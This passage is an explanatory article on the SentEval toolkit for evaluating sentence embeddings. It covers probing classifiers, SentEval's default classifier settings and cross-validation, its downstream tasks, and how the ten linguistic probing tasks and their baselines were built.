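# SentEval and standardised probing of sentence embeddings

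## What are sentence embeddings, and what does probing them mean?

A sentence embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that represents a sentence. The model that produces it is called a sentence encoder. An encoder might turn a five-word sentence and a forty-word sentence into 300 numbers each, which a program can compare or classify with ordinary arithmetic.

SentEval is a software toolkit for evaluating sentence encoders. Conneau and Kiela (2018) introduced it because each research group ran its own evaluation code, with its own text preprocessing, classifiers and settings. On small datasets, such differences can change a result. SentEval evaluates every encoder with the same procedure. It covers 17 downstream tasks, which resemble applications such as sentiment classification, and ten probing tasks, each of which tests whether the embeddings carry one simple property of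 the sentence.

### From a sentence to a vector

The usual starting point is a vector for each word. Word embeddings come from large amounts of text, and the training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Word2vec, GloVe and fastText are widely used methods for producing them. The simplest sentence encoder averages the vectors of the N words in the sentence:

s = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

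If "dogs" has the vector (1, 3) and "bark" has (3, 1), averaging them gives "dogs bark" the embedding (2, 2). Averaging discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same embedding. Researchers call an encoder that averages word vectors a bag of vectors, or CBOW.

A recurrent network takes word order into account. It reads the words one at a time and updates an internal vector, the hidden state, after each one. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) are two common designs. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, uses one LSTM to read from left to right and another to read from right to left, and joins their two states at every word.

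A BiLSTM therefore produces one vector per word, and pooling reduces these to a single vector. Last-state pooling keeps only the final vector. Max pooling takes the largest value in each position across all the words, and mean pooling takes the average. Given the vectors (1, 5), (4, 2) and (3, 3), last-state pooling returns (3, 3) and max pooling returns (4, 5). In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained BiLSTMs on the same data with different pooling and then tested the embeddings on a range of other tasks. Average accuracy was 85.2% with max pooling and 83.1% with mean pooling.

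The max-pooling encoder, which became known as InferSent, was trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The training data were 570,000 human-labelled sentence pairs, and each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

SkipThought is older and needs no labels. In *Skip-Thought Vectors*, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) trained a GRU encoder on 74 million sentences from unpublished novels. The encoder was trained to turn each sentence into a vector from which two decoders could reconstruct the sentences before and after it. The largest version produces 4,800 numbers per sentence.

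*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a transformer of the same name, a network in which the vector for each word draws on all the other words at once. It was trained to predict masked words and to judge whether one passage really followed another. It outputs one vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word), so users have to derive a sentence embedding from these vectors. Some average them. Others take the vector of a special marker at the start of every input, although Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model is trained further on a task.

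Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, measured how poor these improvised embeddings can be. On seven datasets, they compared the similarity of sentences' embeddings with people's ratings of how similar the sentences were, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Averaged GloVe vectors scored 61.3, averaged BERT vectors 54.8, and BERT's vector for the start marker 29.2. Sentence-BERT, which is BERT with extra training on sentence pairs, scored 74.9.

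An untrained encoder, with random weights on top of ordinary word vectors, also serves as a baseline. Its scores indicate how much performance comes from the architecture and the word vectors alone.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a sentence from its embedding. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) explain the method in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, using the tense of the main verb as an example.

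1. Freeze the encoder. Its weights stay as its own training left them, and no later step changes them.
2. Collect sentences with a known tense, such as "The committee rejected the plan" (past) and "The committee rejects the plan" (present). Run each through the encoder and store the embedding next to the label.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the embedding. The words themselves are not part of its input.
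4. Run the probe on embeddings of sentences that played no part in step 3, and count how often it is right.

With equal numbers of past-tense and present-tense sentences, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If the probe reaches 90% on new sentences, the embeddings must contain something that correlates with tense. Conneau and colleagues conclude from such a result that the encoder stores "readable" tense information.

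Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* gives a general description of probing. A model f turns an input x into a representation f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g maps that representation to a property z. The probe's accuracy depends on f and its training data, but also on g and the dataset used to train g. Belinkov also complains that researchers say a good result shows the quality, readability or usability of the information, often without defining these terms.

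The simplest probe in common use is logistic regression. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out, it multiplies each number in the input by a learned weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability:

z = w·x + b,  P(past) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (0.8, −0.5), and training has produced the weights (2, 1) and a bias of −0.1. Then z = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73. That is above one half, so the answer is "past".

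Because z is a weighted sum, the boundary between the two answers is always a straight line (or, with more than two numbers, a flat surface), so it can't separate every arrangement of sentences. For example, if the past-tense sentences were exactly those whose two numbers have the same sign, they would lie in two opposite quadrants of the plane, and no straight line could separate them from the rest.

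A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which has one or more hidden layers between the embedding and the answer, can handle that case. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum and passes it through a non-linear function, and the last layer performs logistic regression on the results. An MLP probe can therefore use information that a logistic regression probe misses, but it can also memorise more of the training data.

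Even the simpler probe, logistic regression, can overfit, meaning that it memorises chance patterns in its training examples and then does badly on new ones. On an InferSent embedding, it has 4,097 parameters for a two-way decision, about as many as there are sentences in the smallest of SentEval's sentiment datasets. Two remedies are standard in this literature. L2 regularisation keeps the weights small by adding a penalty to the training objective that grows with the sum of the squared weights. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on a few of them.

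The strength of the penalty and the dropout rate are hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose outside training. Researchers therefore divide their data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training set, choose hyperparameters on the validation set, and report accuracy on the test set. When a dataset is too small to divide this way, they use cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they split the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until each part has been the test part once, and average the ten results.

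Some similarity tasks do not use a classifier. Instead, the program computes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and compares it with a human rating between 0 and 5. Agreement between the two sets of scores is measured by a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation measures only how closely they agree on the order of the pairs. If the human ratings of three pairs are 1, 2 and 3 and the cosines are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, Spearman correlation is 1 and Pearson correlation is about 0.92. Reimers and Gurevych consider Pearson badly suited to similarity tasks and report Spearman.

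### Downstream tasks and probing tasks

Freezing an encoder and training a simple classifier on its output was already the standard way to test embeddings on applications before anyone used the method to look for linguistic properties. Kiros and colleagues evaluated SkipThought this way on eight tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase detection and question classification. They used only linear classifiers because they wanted to test the vectors themselves, without help from a more powerful model, and to make the results easy to reproduce.

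Tasks of this kind are called downstream or transfer tasks. A typical item in SentEval is the film review "Too slow for a younger crowd, too shallow for an older one", which the classifier should label as negative. High accuracy is good evidence that the embeddings are useful for sorting film reviews, but weak evidence about what they contain, because the classifier could label this review correctly using the word "slow", the repeated "too", or some information about the meaning of the whole sentence, and the score would be the same.

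Conneau and colleagues give an example of a known shortcut from SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man sitting on a chair and rubbing his eyes, and the second says there is no such man. The correct label is contradiction. Lai and Hockenmaier found in 2014 that checking only for explicit negation words gives good accuracy on this dataset. An encoder could therefore do well on this apparent test of reasoning even if its embeddings record little more than the presence of "no" or "not".

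A probing task tests for one narrow property, such as the tense of the main verb. This makes it less realistic than a practical application, but it lets the task's designers list the likely shortcuts and remove many of them from the data. The same task can be used with any encoder that returns a vector. A probing score does not show whether the property matters for any application or whether the original model uses it.

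### The first probing studies

Belinkov traces the approach to 2015, when Köhn trained classifiers on the embeddings of single words, as did Gupta and colleagues in a separate paper. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight applied it to neural machine translation in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* Engineers had built syntactic components into older translation systems. A neural system learned only from pairs of sentences, and Shi and colleagues wanted to know what kind of syntax it picked up and how much. They trained classifiers on the encoder's hidden states to predict, among other things, the tense of the main verb and the sequence of the largest phrases in the sentence.

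According to Conneau and colleagues, it is unclear whether this study controlled for sentence length or vocabulary overlap. Overlap matters a good deal for tense. If "rejected" occurs in both the training and test sentences, a probe can learn to associate traces of that word with the label "past", and its accuracy then reflects word identity more than tense. The training sets were also small, which limited the study to logistic regression, and most of the encoders came from translation models.

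In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) probed general-purpose sentence embeddings for three elementary properties. In the length task, the probe assigned a sentence to one of eight length ranges. In the word-content task, it was given the sentence embedding and the vector of one word, and decided whether the word was in the sentence. In the word-order task, it was given the embedding and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and decided which came first. The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer, which they tuned with some care.

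They compared averaged word vectors with an LSTM auto-encoder, a network that encodes a sentence and then tries to reproduce it, using embeddings of 100 to 1,000 numbers. The LSTM embeddings predicted the sentence's length range with 82% to 87% accuracy, and the averages with 45% to 65%. Always choosing the most common range gives 20%. The averages' accuracy seems surprising at first, because dividing by the number of words should remove information about length.

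The explanation is statistical. If the values in each position of the word vectors scatter around zero with variance σ², and the words are roughly independent, the average of N of them has variance σ²/N. Longer sentences therefore have shorter vectors, and quadrupling the number of words halves the vector's typical length. Adi and colleagues confirmed this in their data. When they replaced every word with a random one, accuracy fell only slightly, so it did not come mainly from words that tend to occur in long sentences.

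Averaged embeddings with only 100 or 300 dimensions beat the LSTM by a wide margin on word content. The LSTM did best at 750 dimensions and got worse at 1,000.

In the word-order test, the most instructive of the three, the LSTM with 1,000 numbers reached 91% and the averages reached 70%, although an average contains no information about order. Adi and colleagues therefore ran the test again without the sentence embedding, giving the probe only the two word vectors. Accuracy dropped by about three points for the averages and by a great deal for the LSTM. Most of the 70% came from the probe having learned, from its own training data, that some English words tend to precede others. Without the second run, a reader could easily have credited the embedding with that information.

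A further experiment shuffled the words of each sentence before encoding. The averages then fell to chance on word order, as expected, while the LSTM hardly changed on any task. SkipThought's scores fell on all three tasks, most of all on length (from 82.1% to 68.2%), which suggests that its encoding relies on the patterns of normal text. Its scores are hard to compare with the others because its embeddings had 4,800 dimensions and it was trained on a different corpus.

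The study has several limitations. Adi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks cover only surface properties, not syntax or meaning. Conneau and colleagues object to including word vectors in the probe's input, because these add word-level information to a test of the sentence embedding. The probing sentences were a subset of those used to train the averages and the auto-encoder. This was a deliberate choice to show each encoder at its best, but it leaves performance on unfamiliar text untested. The probe's hidden layer was always as wide as its input, so larger embeddings also got larger probes, and comparisons across embedding sizes cannot separate the two effects.

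Conneau and colleagues assembled ten probing tasks in 2018. They took the tense and top-level phrase tasks from Shi and colleagues, and the length and word-content tasks from Adi and colleagues. They changed the word-content task so that the sentence embedding is the only input, and they kept the verb forms in the tense task's test sentences out of its training sentences.

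## How does SentEval turn an encoder into a score?

### What the user writes

SentEval is a Python library that requires only one function from its user, `batcher`, which takes a list of sentences and returns an array with one embedding per row. The encoder inside `batcher` can run in any machine-learning framework, or in another programming language, as long as Python can load the vectors.

An optional second function, `prepare`, receives every sentence in a task before encoding starts, so it suits work that needs the whole vocabulary. `batcher` receives only one batch at a time. In Conneau and Kiela's example script for averaged word vectors, `prepare` lists the words in the task and loads their vectors from a file. `batcher` then averages the vectors of the words in each sentence. It skips words that have no vector, and returns a row of zeros if no word in the sentence has one.

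Several settings that affect scores appear only in the code, not in the paper that introduced SentEval. Conneau and Kiela's GitHub repository dates from May 2017 and was last updated on 19 March 2024. It had 37 open issues in April 2025. Other projects include their own copies, some of them modified. For example, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022) distribute a copy with *Don't Judge a Language Model by Its Last Layer*, their paper on combining a language model's layers into one sentence embedding. Their changes affect only the similarity tasks.

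SentEval passes the test sentences, without their labels, to `prepare` along with the training sentences. In the code for one task, a programmer asks in a comment whether the two should be separated at this point. Mixing them is harmless when `prepare` only looks up word vectors, but an encoder that used `prepare` to count word frequencies would be adapting to the test text.

SentEval handles everything else and keeps the encoder frozen. A script downloads the datasets and splits the text into tokens with the Moses tokeniser, a standard tool from machine translation. An encoder that expects ordinary text gets these tokens joined by spaces, so a full stop is separated from the last word. For the simplest tasks, SentEval sorts the sentences by length so that each batch contains sentences of similar length and needs less padding. It then passes the batches to `batcher`, stacks the embeddings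 into one large matrix and trains a classifier on that matrix.

### The default settings

Conneau and Kiela publish two sets of parameters, a default set and a prototyping set. They recommend the default for results comparable with the literature. The prototyping set is for frequent checks, such as scoring an encoder after every epoch of its own training. With it, the classification tasks run about five times faster, but the results are slightly worse.

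| Parameter | Default | Prototyping | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nhid` | 0 | 0 | Hidden units in the classifier; 0 means logistic regression |
| `optim` | Adam | RMSprop | The optimiser, which adjusts the weights after each batch |
| `batch_size` | 64 | 128 | Training examples per adjustment |
| `epoch_size` | 4 | 2 | Passes through the training data between checks on the validation data |
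| `tenacity` | 5 | 3 | How many checks without improvement the training tolerates |
| `kfold` | 10 | 5 | Number of parts in cross-validation |

Users can easily run SentEval with the wrong parameters. The documentation presents the example scripts for averaged word vectors and InferSent as the way to reproduce published results, but these scripts use the prototyping parameters. The paper also gives 10 as the default number of folds, while the code uses 5 if the user leaves out `kfold`.

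The name `epoch_size` is confusing, because an epoch usually means one pass through the training data. With the default, the classifier makes four passes, measures its accuracy on the validation data, makes four more, and so on. `tenacity` determines when this ends. In Facebook's classifier code, a counter goes up each time validation accuracy fails to beat its previous best, and it never goes back to zero. Training ends at the sixth failure. Suppose that successive checks give these accuracies:

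78.0, 79.1, 79.0, 79.4, 79.2, 79.3, 79.4, 79.1, 79.0

The third check is the first failure. The fourth sets a new best but does not reset the counter, and the next five checks all fail (equalling the best does not count as beating it). Training stops at the ninth check, after 36 passes, and SentEval restores the weights from the fourth. Many stopping rules reset the counter after every improvement, which would have let this classifier continue. Since the first check always counts as an improvement, training takes at least 28 passes with the default parameters and 10 with the prototyping ones. The code also limits training to about 200 passes.

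Under the default settings, SentEval tunes only the strength of the L2 penalty. Everything else in the table stays the same for every encoder. In Facebook's validation code, the search covers four strengths:

λ = 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01

SentEval trains a classifier with each of four values of the penalty strength λ and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. It does not rescale the embeddings first. If an encoder's vectors contain small numbers, the classifier needs larger weights to produce the same output, so a given penalty restricts it more. The search over λ can partly compensate for this, but only within the range of the four values.

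These values apply when SentEval trains its classifiers with PyTorch, a library for neural networks. Users without a graphics processor can switch to scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, for many of the tasks. Scikit-learn sets the penalty through a parameter C, where a larger C means a weaker penalty. SentEval tries six values of C from 0.25 to 8, or seven from 0.5 to 32 on tasks that have a training set and a test set but no validation set. With scikit-learn, SentEval also ignores the classifier parameters in the table, so a user who asks for an MLP gets logistic regression. Two scores from the "default" SentEval can therefore come from different optimisers, stopping rules and penalties, depending on the library.

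SentEval uses a random seed of 1111 unless the user changes it. The seed determines the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples, and SentEval resets it for every new classifier. The four tasks that use nested cross-validation also use 1111 to assign sentences to folds, but that value is hard-coded, so changing the seed gives new starting weights without changing the folds. For a classification task, SentEval returns the validation accuracy, the test accuracy and the number of examples. It doesn't estimate how much the accuracy would vary over repeated runs.

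### How SentEval separates tuning from testing

SentEval keeps the choice of penalty apart from the test in one of three ways, depending on how the dataset comes divided.

Four datasets (MR, CR, SUBJ and MPQA) have no predefined splits, so SentEval uses nested ten-fold cross-validation on them. In each round, it holds out one of ten parts for testing and runs a second ten-fold cross-validation on the other nine to compare the four penalties. It then trains a new classifier on all nine parts with the best penalty and tests it on the held-out part.

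A single score requires training 410 classifiers. Each of the ten outer folds needs 40 to choose the penalty (four values, each tested on ten inner folds) and one more for the test. Using five folds instead of ten reduces the total to 105, which explains much of the speed of the prototyping settings.

TREC and MRPC come with a training set and a test set. SentEval chooses the penalty by ordinary ten-fold cross-validation on the training set, then trains a final classifier with that penalty and scores it on the test set. For these two tasks and the four above, SentEval holds back a random 5% of the final PyTorch classifier's training data to decide when to stop training.

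The remaining classification tasks, including all ten probing tasks, have fixed training, validation and test sets. SentEval trains one classifier per penalty, compares them on the validation set, and retrains with the best penalty. It also uses the validation set to decide when to stop training, which somewhat inflates the validation accuracy but not the test accuracy.

For SNLI, the largest of these datasets, SentEval's code skips the search and sets the penalty to almost zero. It checks validation accuracy after every pass instead of every fourth, and stops after at most about 15 passes.

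### The downstream tasks

Conneau and Kiela's documentation gives the number of downstream tasks as 17 but lists 18. The total is 17 if the two versions of SST count as one. The sizes below are rounded, as in the documentation.

| Task | What the embeddings have to predict | Training | Test | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Positive or negative film review | 11,000 | All, in turn | Nested ten-fold |
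| CR | Positive or negative product review | 4,000 | All, in turn | Nested ten-fold |
| SUBJ | Subjective or objective sentence | 10,000 | All, in turn | Nested ten-fold |
| MPQA | Positive or negative opinion in a short phrase | 11,000 | All, in turn | Nested ten-fold |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative film review | 67,000 | 1,800 | Fixed split |
| SST-5 | Film review sentiment in five grades | 8,500 | 2,200 | Fixed split |
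| TREC | Type of question, out of six | 6,000 | 500 | Ten-fold on training set |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 4,100 | 1,700 | Ten-fold on training set |
| SICK-E | Entailment, contradiction or neither | 4,500 | 4,900 | Fixed split |
| SNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | 550,000 | 9,800 | Fixed split |
| SICK-R | How related two sentences are | 4,500 | 4,900 | Fixed split, regression |
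| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 5,700 | 1,400 | Fixed split, regression |
| STS 2012 to 2016 (five tasks) | How similar two sentences are | None | 1,500 to 9,200 each | Cosine similarity |
| COCO | Which caption belongs to which image | 567,000 | Five sets of 1,000 images | Fixed split, ranking |

Half of the rows involve a single sentence, and its embedding goes straight into the classifier. For a pair of sentences, SentEval has to combine two embeddings, u and v, into one input. According to Conneau and Kiela, the classifier for natural language inference receives four parts joined end to end:

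(u, v, |u − v|, u∗v)

Here |u − v| is the absolute difference and u∗v is the product, both computed position by position. If u = (2, −1) and v = (1, 3), the difference is (1, 4) and the product is (2, −3), so the classifier receives the eight numbers (2, −1, 1, 3, 1, 4, 2, −3). The difference is small wherever the two embeddings agree, and a weighted sum of u and v alone could not express this agreement.

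The code uses all four parts only for SNLI. In the copy that Oh and colleagues distribute, whose listed changes do not affect these tasks, the classifiers for SICK-E and MRPC receive only the difference and the product, which stay the same when u and v are swapped. This is reasonable for MRPC, because paraphrase works in both directions. But entailment can hold in only one direction. "A girl is riding a carousel" entails "the carousel is moving", but the reverse is not true. A SICK-E classifier has to give the same answer for both orders, however good the embeddings are.

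SICK-R and STS-B have human ratings instead of categories. SentEval uses a method from Tai and colleagues (2015) to turn each rating into a probability distribution over the whole numbers from 1 to 5. A rating of 3.6 becomes a probability of 0.4 for 3 and 0.6 for 4. A linear classifier learns to predict these distributions from the difference and the product of the two sentence embeddings. Its predicted rating is the average of the five numbers, weighted by their probabilities. SentEval reports the Pearson and Spearman correlations between predicted and human ratings. Users cannot change the classifier on these two tasks, and it has no L2 penalty.

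SentEval scores the STS tasks from 2012 to 2016 without any training, by correlating the cosine similarities between sentence embeddings with human ratings. Each year's task has several subtasks with text from different sources, such as news headlines, forum posts and image descriptions. SentEval reports both the plain average of the subtask correlations and an average weighted by the number of pairs in each subtask.

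Oh and colleagues' copy differs from the original in these similarity tasks. It adds a third figure for each year, a single correlation over all the pooled pairs, which also depends on whether the cosines are on the same scale across subtasks. It also drops the trained classifier from SICK-R and STS-B and uses the plain cosine. Both tasks keep their old names in the program, and the original method is now under names that end in "finetune". An STS-B score reported as "from SentEval" may therefore come from either method.

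COCO tests whether a caption's embedding can help to find the matching image, and the other way round. SentEval supplies a vector of 2,048 numbers for each image, from an existing image-recognition network. It learns two linear maps, one for captions and one for images, that place both in the same space. During training, each mismatched pair adds a penalty of

max(0, α − s(match) + s(mismatch))

where s is the cosine similarity and the margin α is 0.2 in the code. If the right caption has a similarity of 0.7 to an image and a wrong one has 0.6, the penalty is 0.1. At 0.4, the wrong caption is far enough away and adds nothing. SentEval then ranks the candidates and reports how often the right one is among the first one, five or ten, along with its median rank.

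### The separate recipe for probing tasks

The probing tasks run through the same code, but the main results that Conneau and colleagues published do not come from the default settings. They used an MLP with one hidden layer and a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that logistic regression also uses, which worked better for them than the similar function tanh. For each probing task they tuned three hyperparameters on the validation set:

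- the number of hidden units (50, 100 or 200)
- the dropout rate (0, 0.1 or 0.2)
- the strength of the L2 penalty

SentEval automates only the search over penalties. Following the published MLP procedure means running each task nine times, once for every combination of hidden size and dropout rate, and picking the run with the best validation accuracy. Each run trains four probes to choose the penalty and a fifth for the test, so each task requires 45 probes, each trained on 100,000 sentences. With the default parameters, the probing tasks use logistic regression instead, and the scores should be compared with the logistic regression results in Conneau and colleagues' appendix. The difference can be large. With averaged fastText vectors, accuracy on sentence length is 54.8% with logistic regression and 66.6% with the MLP.

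Word content, the task of deciding which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, is an exception to this procedure. Conneau and colleagues report logistic regression for it because it consistently performed better. A likely reason is that an MLP with at most 200 hidden units has to represent the evidence for 1,000 possible answers in no more than 200 numbers. If a user requests hidden units, the code resets the number to zero for this task and leaves it unchanged for the other nine.

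The documentation lists tanh as the MLP's default activation function, but the code uses the sigmoid, in line with the recipe. Unusually, the code applies dropout to each hidden unit's weighted sum before the sigmoid, so a dropped unit still passes 0.5, the sigmoid of zero, to the next layer.

### From one sentence to a reported accuracy

CR, the smallest of the classification datasets, contains this positive review: "We tried it out christmas night and it worked great." With averaged fastText vectors and the default settings, SentEval processes the review in the following steps.

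1. The text becomes eleven tokens, counting the full stop, and the label "positive" becomes the number 1.
2. `prepare` loads the fastText vectors for all the words in the dataset. `batcher` averages the eleven vectors of this sentence, counting "it" twice, and returns 300 numbers. If the file has no vector for "christmas" without its capital letter, the average covers ten.
3. The 300 numbers become one row in a matrix of about 4,000 rows. From here on, SentEval makes no use of the words.
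4. SentEval divides the rows into ten parts of about 400. Suppose this sentence is in the third part. In nine of the ten rounds, it helps to train the classifier or to choose its settings. In the third round, it is a test sentence.
5. In that round, about 3,600 rows remain. SentEval trains 40 classifiers on them, ten for each penalty, and picks the penalty with the best average accuracy. It then trains a final classifier on about 3,420 rows and uses the other 180 to decide when to stop.
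6. The final classifier computes one weighted sum for each label and picks the larger. If the sums are 0.9 for positive and −0.3 for negative, the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 0.77. The answer is right. If the classifier is right on 321 of the 400 test sentences, the accuracy for this round is 80.25%.
7. SentEval averages the accuracies of the ten rounds.

Conneau and Kiela report 80.2% for this encoder with logistic regression. Always giving the more common answer would score 63.8%. The review about Christmas night accounts for one four-thousandth of the result, or 0.025 percentage points.

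## What do the ten probing tasks test, and how were they built?

Conneau and colleagues set four criteria for their probing tasks. First, the probe should receive only one sentence embedding, so that word vectors or a second sentence cannot help it. Second, each task should allow a large training set, because a probe may need many parameters to detect a property that the embedding encodes non-linearly. Third, the tasks should control for nuisance variables, such as sentence length or telltale words, which can lead a probe to the right answer even if the embedding does not encode the property being tested. Fourth, and most important in their view, the tasks should cover an interesting range of linguistic properties.

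They consider the resulting set reasonably representative but not exhaustive. The copy of SentEval's code that comes with *Don't Judge a Language Model by Its Last Layer* still has a comment about possibly adding a task on voice (active or passive).

The first criterion rules out the word-order test that Adi and colleagues used, because its probe also received the vectors of two words. The new set instead tests word order by changing the sentence.

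### The sentences and their labels

All the sentences come from the Toronto Book Corpus, a large collection of novels. Conneau and colleagues used a random portion that another group had already preprocessed, and kept only sentences of 5 to 28 words. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

Programs produced all the labels, without human annotators. For two tasks, a program determines the label from the words alone. For three others, it alters half of the sentences and records which ones it altered. The labels for the remaining five tasks come from the Stanford Parser, which assigns a part of speech to each word, groups the words into nested phrases, and identifies the subject and object of each verb. Conneau and colleagues used a 2017 version with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of weighted rules for building phrases from smaller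 ones. The parser picks the most probable tree under these rules, and a wrong tree can produce a wrong label.

### Surface tasks

A program could solve the two surface tasks by looking at the words, with no knowledge of grammar or meaning. In sentence length (SentLen), the probe assigns each sentence to one of six length ranges. Conneau and colleagues describe the ranges as equally wide, but this seems to be only roughly true. Lengths run from 5 to 28, so six equal ranges would cover four lengths each, but an example in their conference slides has a range of 21 to 25, which covers five. Federation University Australia's *Probing Datasets for Noisy Texts*, which later adapted five of the tasks to Twitter messages, uses the ranges 5–8, 9–12, 13–16, 17–20, 21–25 and 26–29, plus two longer ones. If the original has the same boundaries, its last range covers only three lengths, 26 to 28.

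In word content (WC), the probe must identify which of 1,000 target words a sentence contains. The targets rank between 2,000 and 3,000 by frequency in the corpus, and every sentence contains exactly one of them. For a sentence that begins "Helen took a pen from her purse and wrote something", the answer is "wrote". The classes are balanced, and each word has only about 100 training sentences. The target list in Hugging Face's *Linguistic Probing Benchmark from SentEval* (2020), a program for loading the data, reflects the source corpus. It includes "werewolf", "fangs", gestures such as "shrug" and "frown", and dozens of first names.

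In Adi and colleagues' version of the word-content task, the probe was given one word and had to predict whether the sentence contained it. They chose the wrong words from words that were correct answers for other sentences, so that a probe could not succeed by learning which words are usually wrong. Conneau and colleagues' version does not need this precaution because the probe never receives a candidate word.

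### Syntactic tasks

In bigram shift (BShift), the probe distinguishes intact sentences from those in which two neighbouring words have been swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?" The swap leaves the set of words unchanged, so an encoder that ignores word order cannot detect it. In this example, the pairs of neighbouring words are ordinary English ("what you", "you are", "are doing"), and only the sentence as a whole is wrong. Other swaps are easier to spot, such as "This new was information."

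Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, add that the swaps exclude punctuation marks and the beginning of the sentence, because a misplaced full stop or capital letter could reveal the answer. They also provide evidence that probes respond to the swap itself. They trained a probe on sentence embeddings made by averaging BERT's token vectors, then used the probe's gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the correct answer. The released data do not record which words were swapped, so they made their own swaps in the original test sentences. The two swapped words contributed markedly more after the swap.

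The tree depth task (TreeDepth) tests for how deeply a sentence's phrases are nested. Depth is the length of the longest path from the root of the parser's tree to a word, and the probe chooses among eight depths, from 5 to 12. Long sentences usually have deeper trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled the sentences in a way that separates depth from length. One of their examples has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5, because its subject, "my past, my fears, and my thoughts", places three phrases side by side instead of nesting them. Conversely, "I think he knows she lied" is short but contains a clause within a clause within a clause.

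Conneau and colleagues do not describe their sampling procedure in detail. When Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal rebuilt the tasks from Wikipedia in *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* (2019), they replaced it with a simple one, taking the same number of trees of each depth within each length range. If 100 sentences of 9 to 12 words have depth 6 and 100 have depth 7, and the same holds in the other ranges, a sentence's length range does not help to guess its depth.

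The third syntactic task, top constituents (TopConst), classifies sentences by the sequence of phrases directly below the sentence node in the parse tree. For example, "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared." divides into an adverb phrase, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop (ADVP NP VP .). The 19 most common sequences each have their own class, and all other sequences share a twentieth. Some classes are made up of questions, and others of sentences that start with a conjunction. Ravishankar and colleagues left this task out because sentence structures varied much less in Wikipedia than in the novels.

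### Semantic tasks

In Tense, the probe classifies the verb of the main clause as present or past. In subject number (SubjNum), it classifies the subject of the main clause as singular or plural, and in object number (ObjNum), it does the same for the direct object. "The hobbits waited patiently" has a plural subject, and "She opened the letter" has a singular object. In all three tasks, word forms that are targets in the training set are not targets in the validation or test set, so a probe that has learned that "hobbits" is plural is tested on other nouns.

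Conneau and colleagues class the tense and number tasks as semantic, although tense and number are matters of grammar. They argue that a model which treats each word as an indivisible unit has no access to the endings "-ed" and "-s", so it has to rely on what the sentence describes, such as whether the event took place in the past. They admit that the boundary between the syntactic and semantic tasks is "somewhat arbitrary".

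The argument is even weaker for many newer models. BERT splits words that are missing from its vocabulary into pieces, so an unfamiliar past-tense verb can end in a separate token "ed". Mohebbi and colleagues found that the pieces "ed" and "s" were among the tokens contributing most to the probe's answers on Tense. Keeping the training and test verbs separate does not prevent them from sharing these endings, so a probe can learn what an ending means from a training verb and apply it to a test verb.

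Semantic odd man out (SOMO) tests whether one word is out of place. In half of the sentences, a program replaced a random noun or verb with another word of the same kind. In one example, "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", the original had "ploy" instead of "spoonful". Conneau and colleagues added three controls:

- The new word forms pairs with its two neighbours that are about as frequent in the corpus as the original pairs, so the probe cannot rely on a rare combination.
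- No sentence appears in both its original and its altered form.
- No replacement occurs in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

Coordination inversion (CoordInv) uses sentences made of two clauses joined by a word such as "and" or "but". Half of them have their clauses swapped. One of the original sentences is "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one". The altered version starts with the clause about feeling and puts the one about memories after "but". Both versions are grammatical, and a reader has to judge which order makes the better argument or story. Conneau and colleagues balanced the sentences for clause length and again used each sentence in only one version.

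### Baselines and human bounds

Conneau and colleagues compared their encoders with several simple baselines. The majority vote always gives the most common class. The length baseline is a linear classifier whose only input is the number of words. Two further baselines use Naive Bayes, a classifier that learns how typical each word is of each class and adds up the evidence as if the words were independent:

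score(class) = log P(class) + Σ log P(word | class)

It weights words by tf-idf, which gives rare words more influence than common ones, and picks the class with the highest score. The second version also counts pairs of neighbouring words. The last baseline is a probe on averaged fastText vectors. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Classes | Majority vote | Length | Words | Words and pairs | Averaged vectors | Human bound |
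|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 6 | 20.0 | 100 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 66.6 | 100 |
| WC | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 97.8 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 100 |
| BShift | 2 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 63.8 | 50.8 | 98.0 |
| TreeDepth | 8 | 17.9 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 24.6 | 37.1 | 84.0 |
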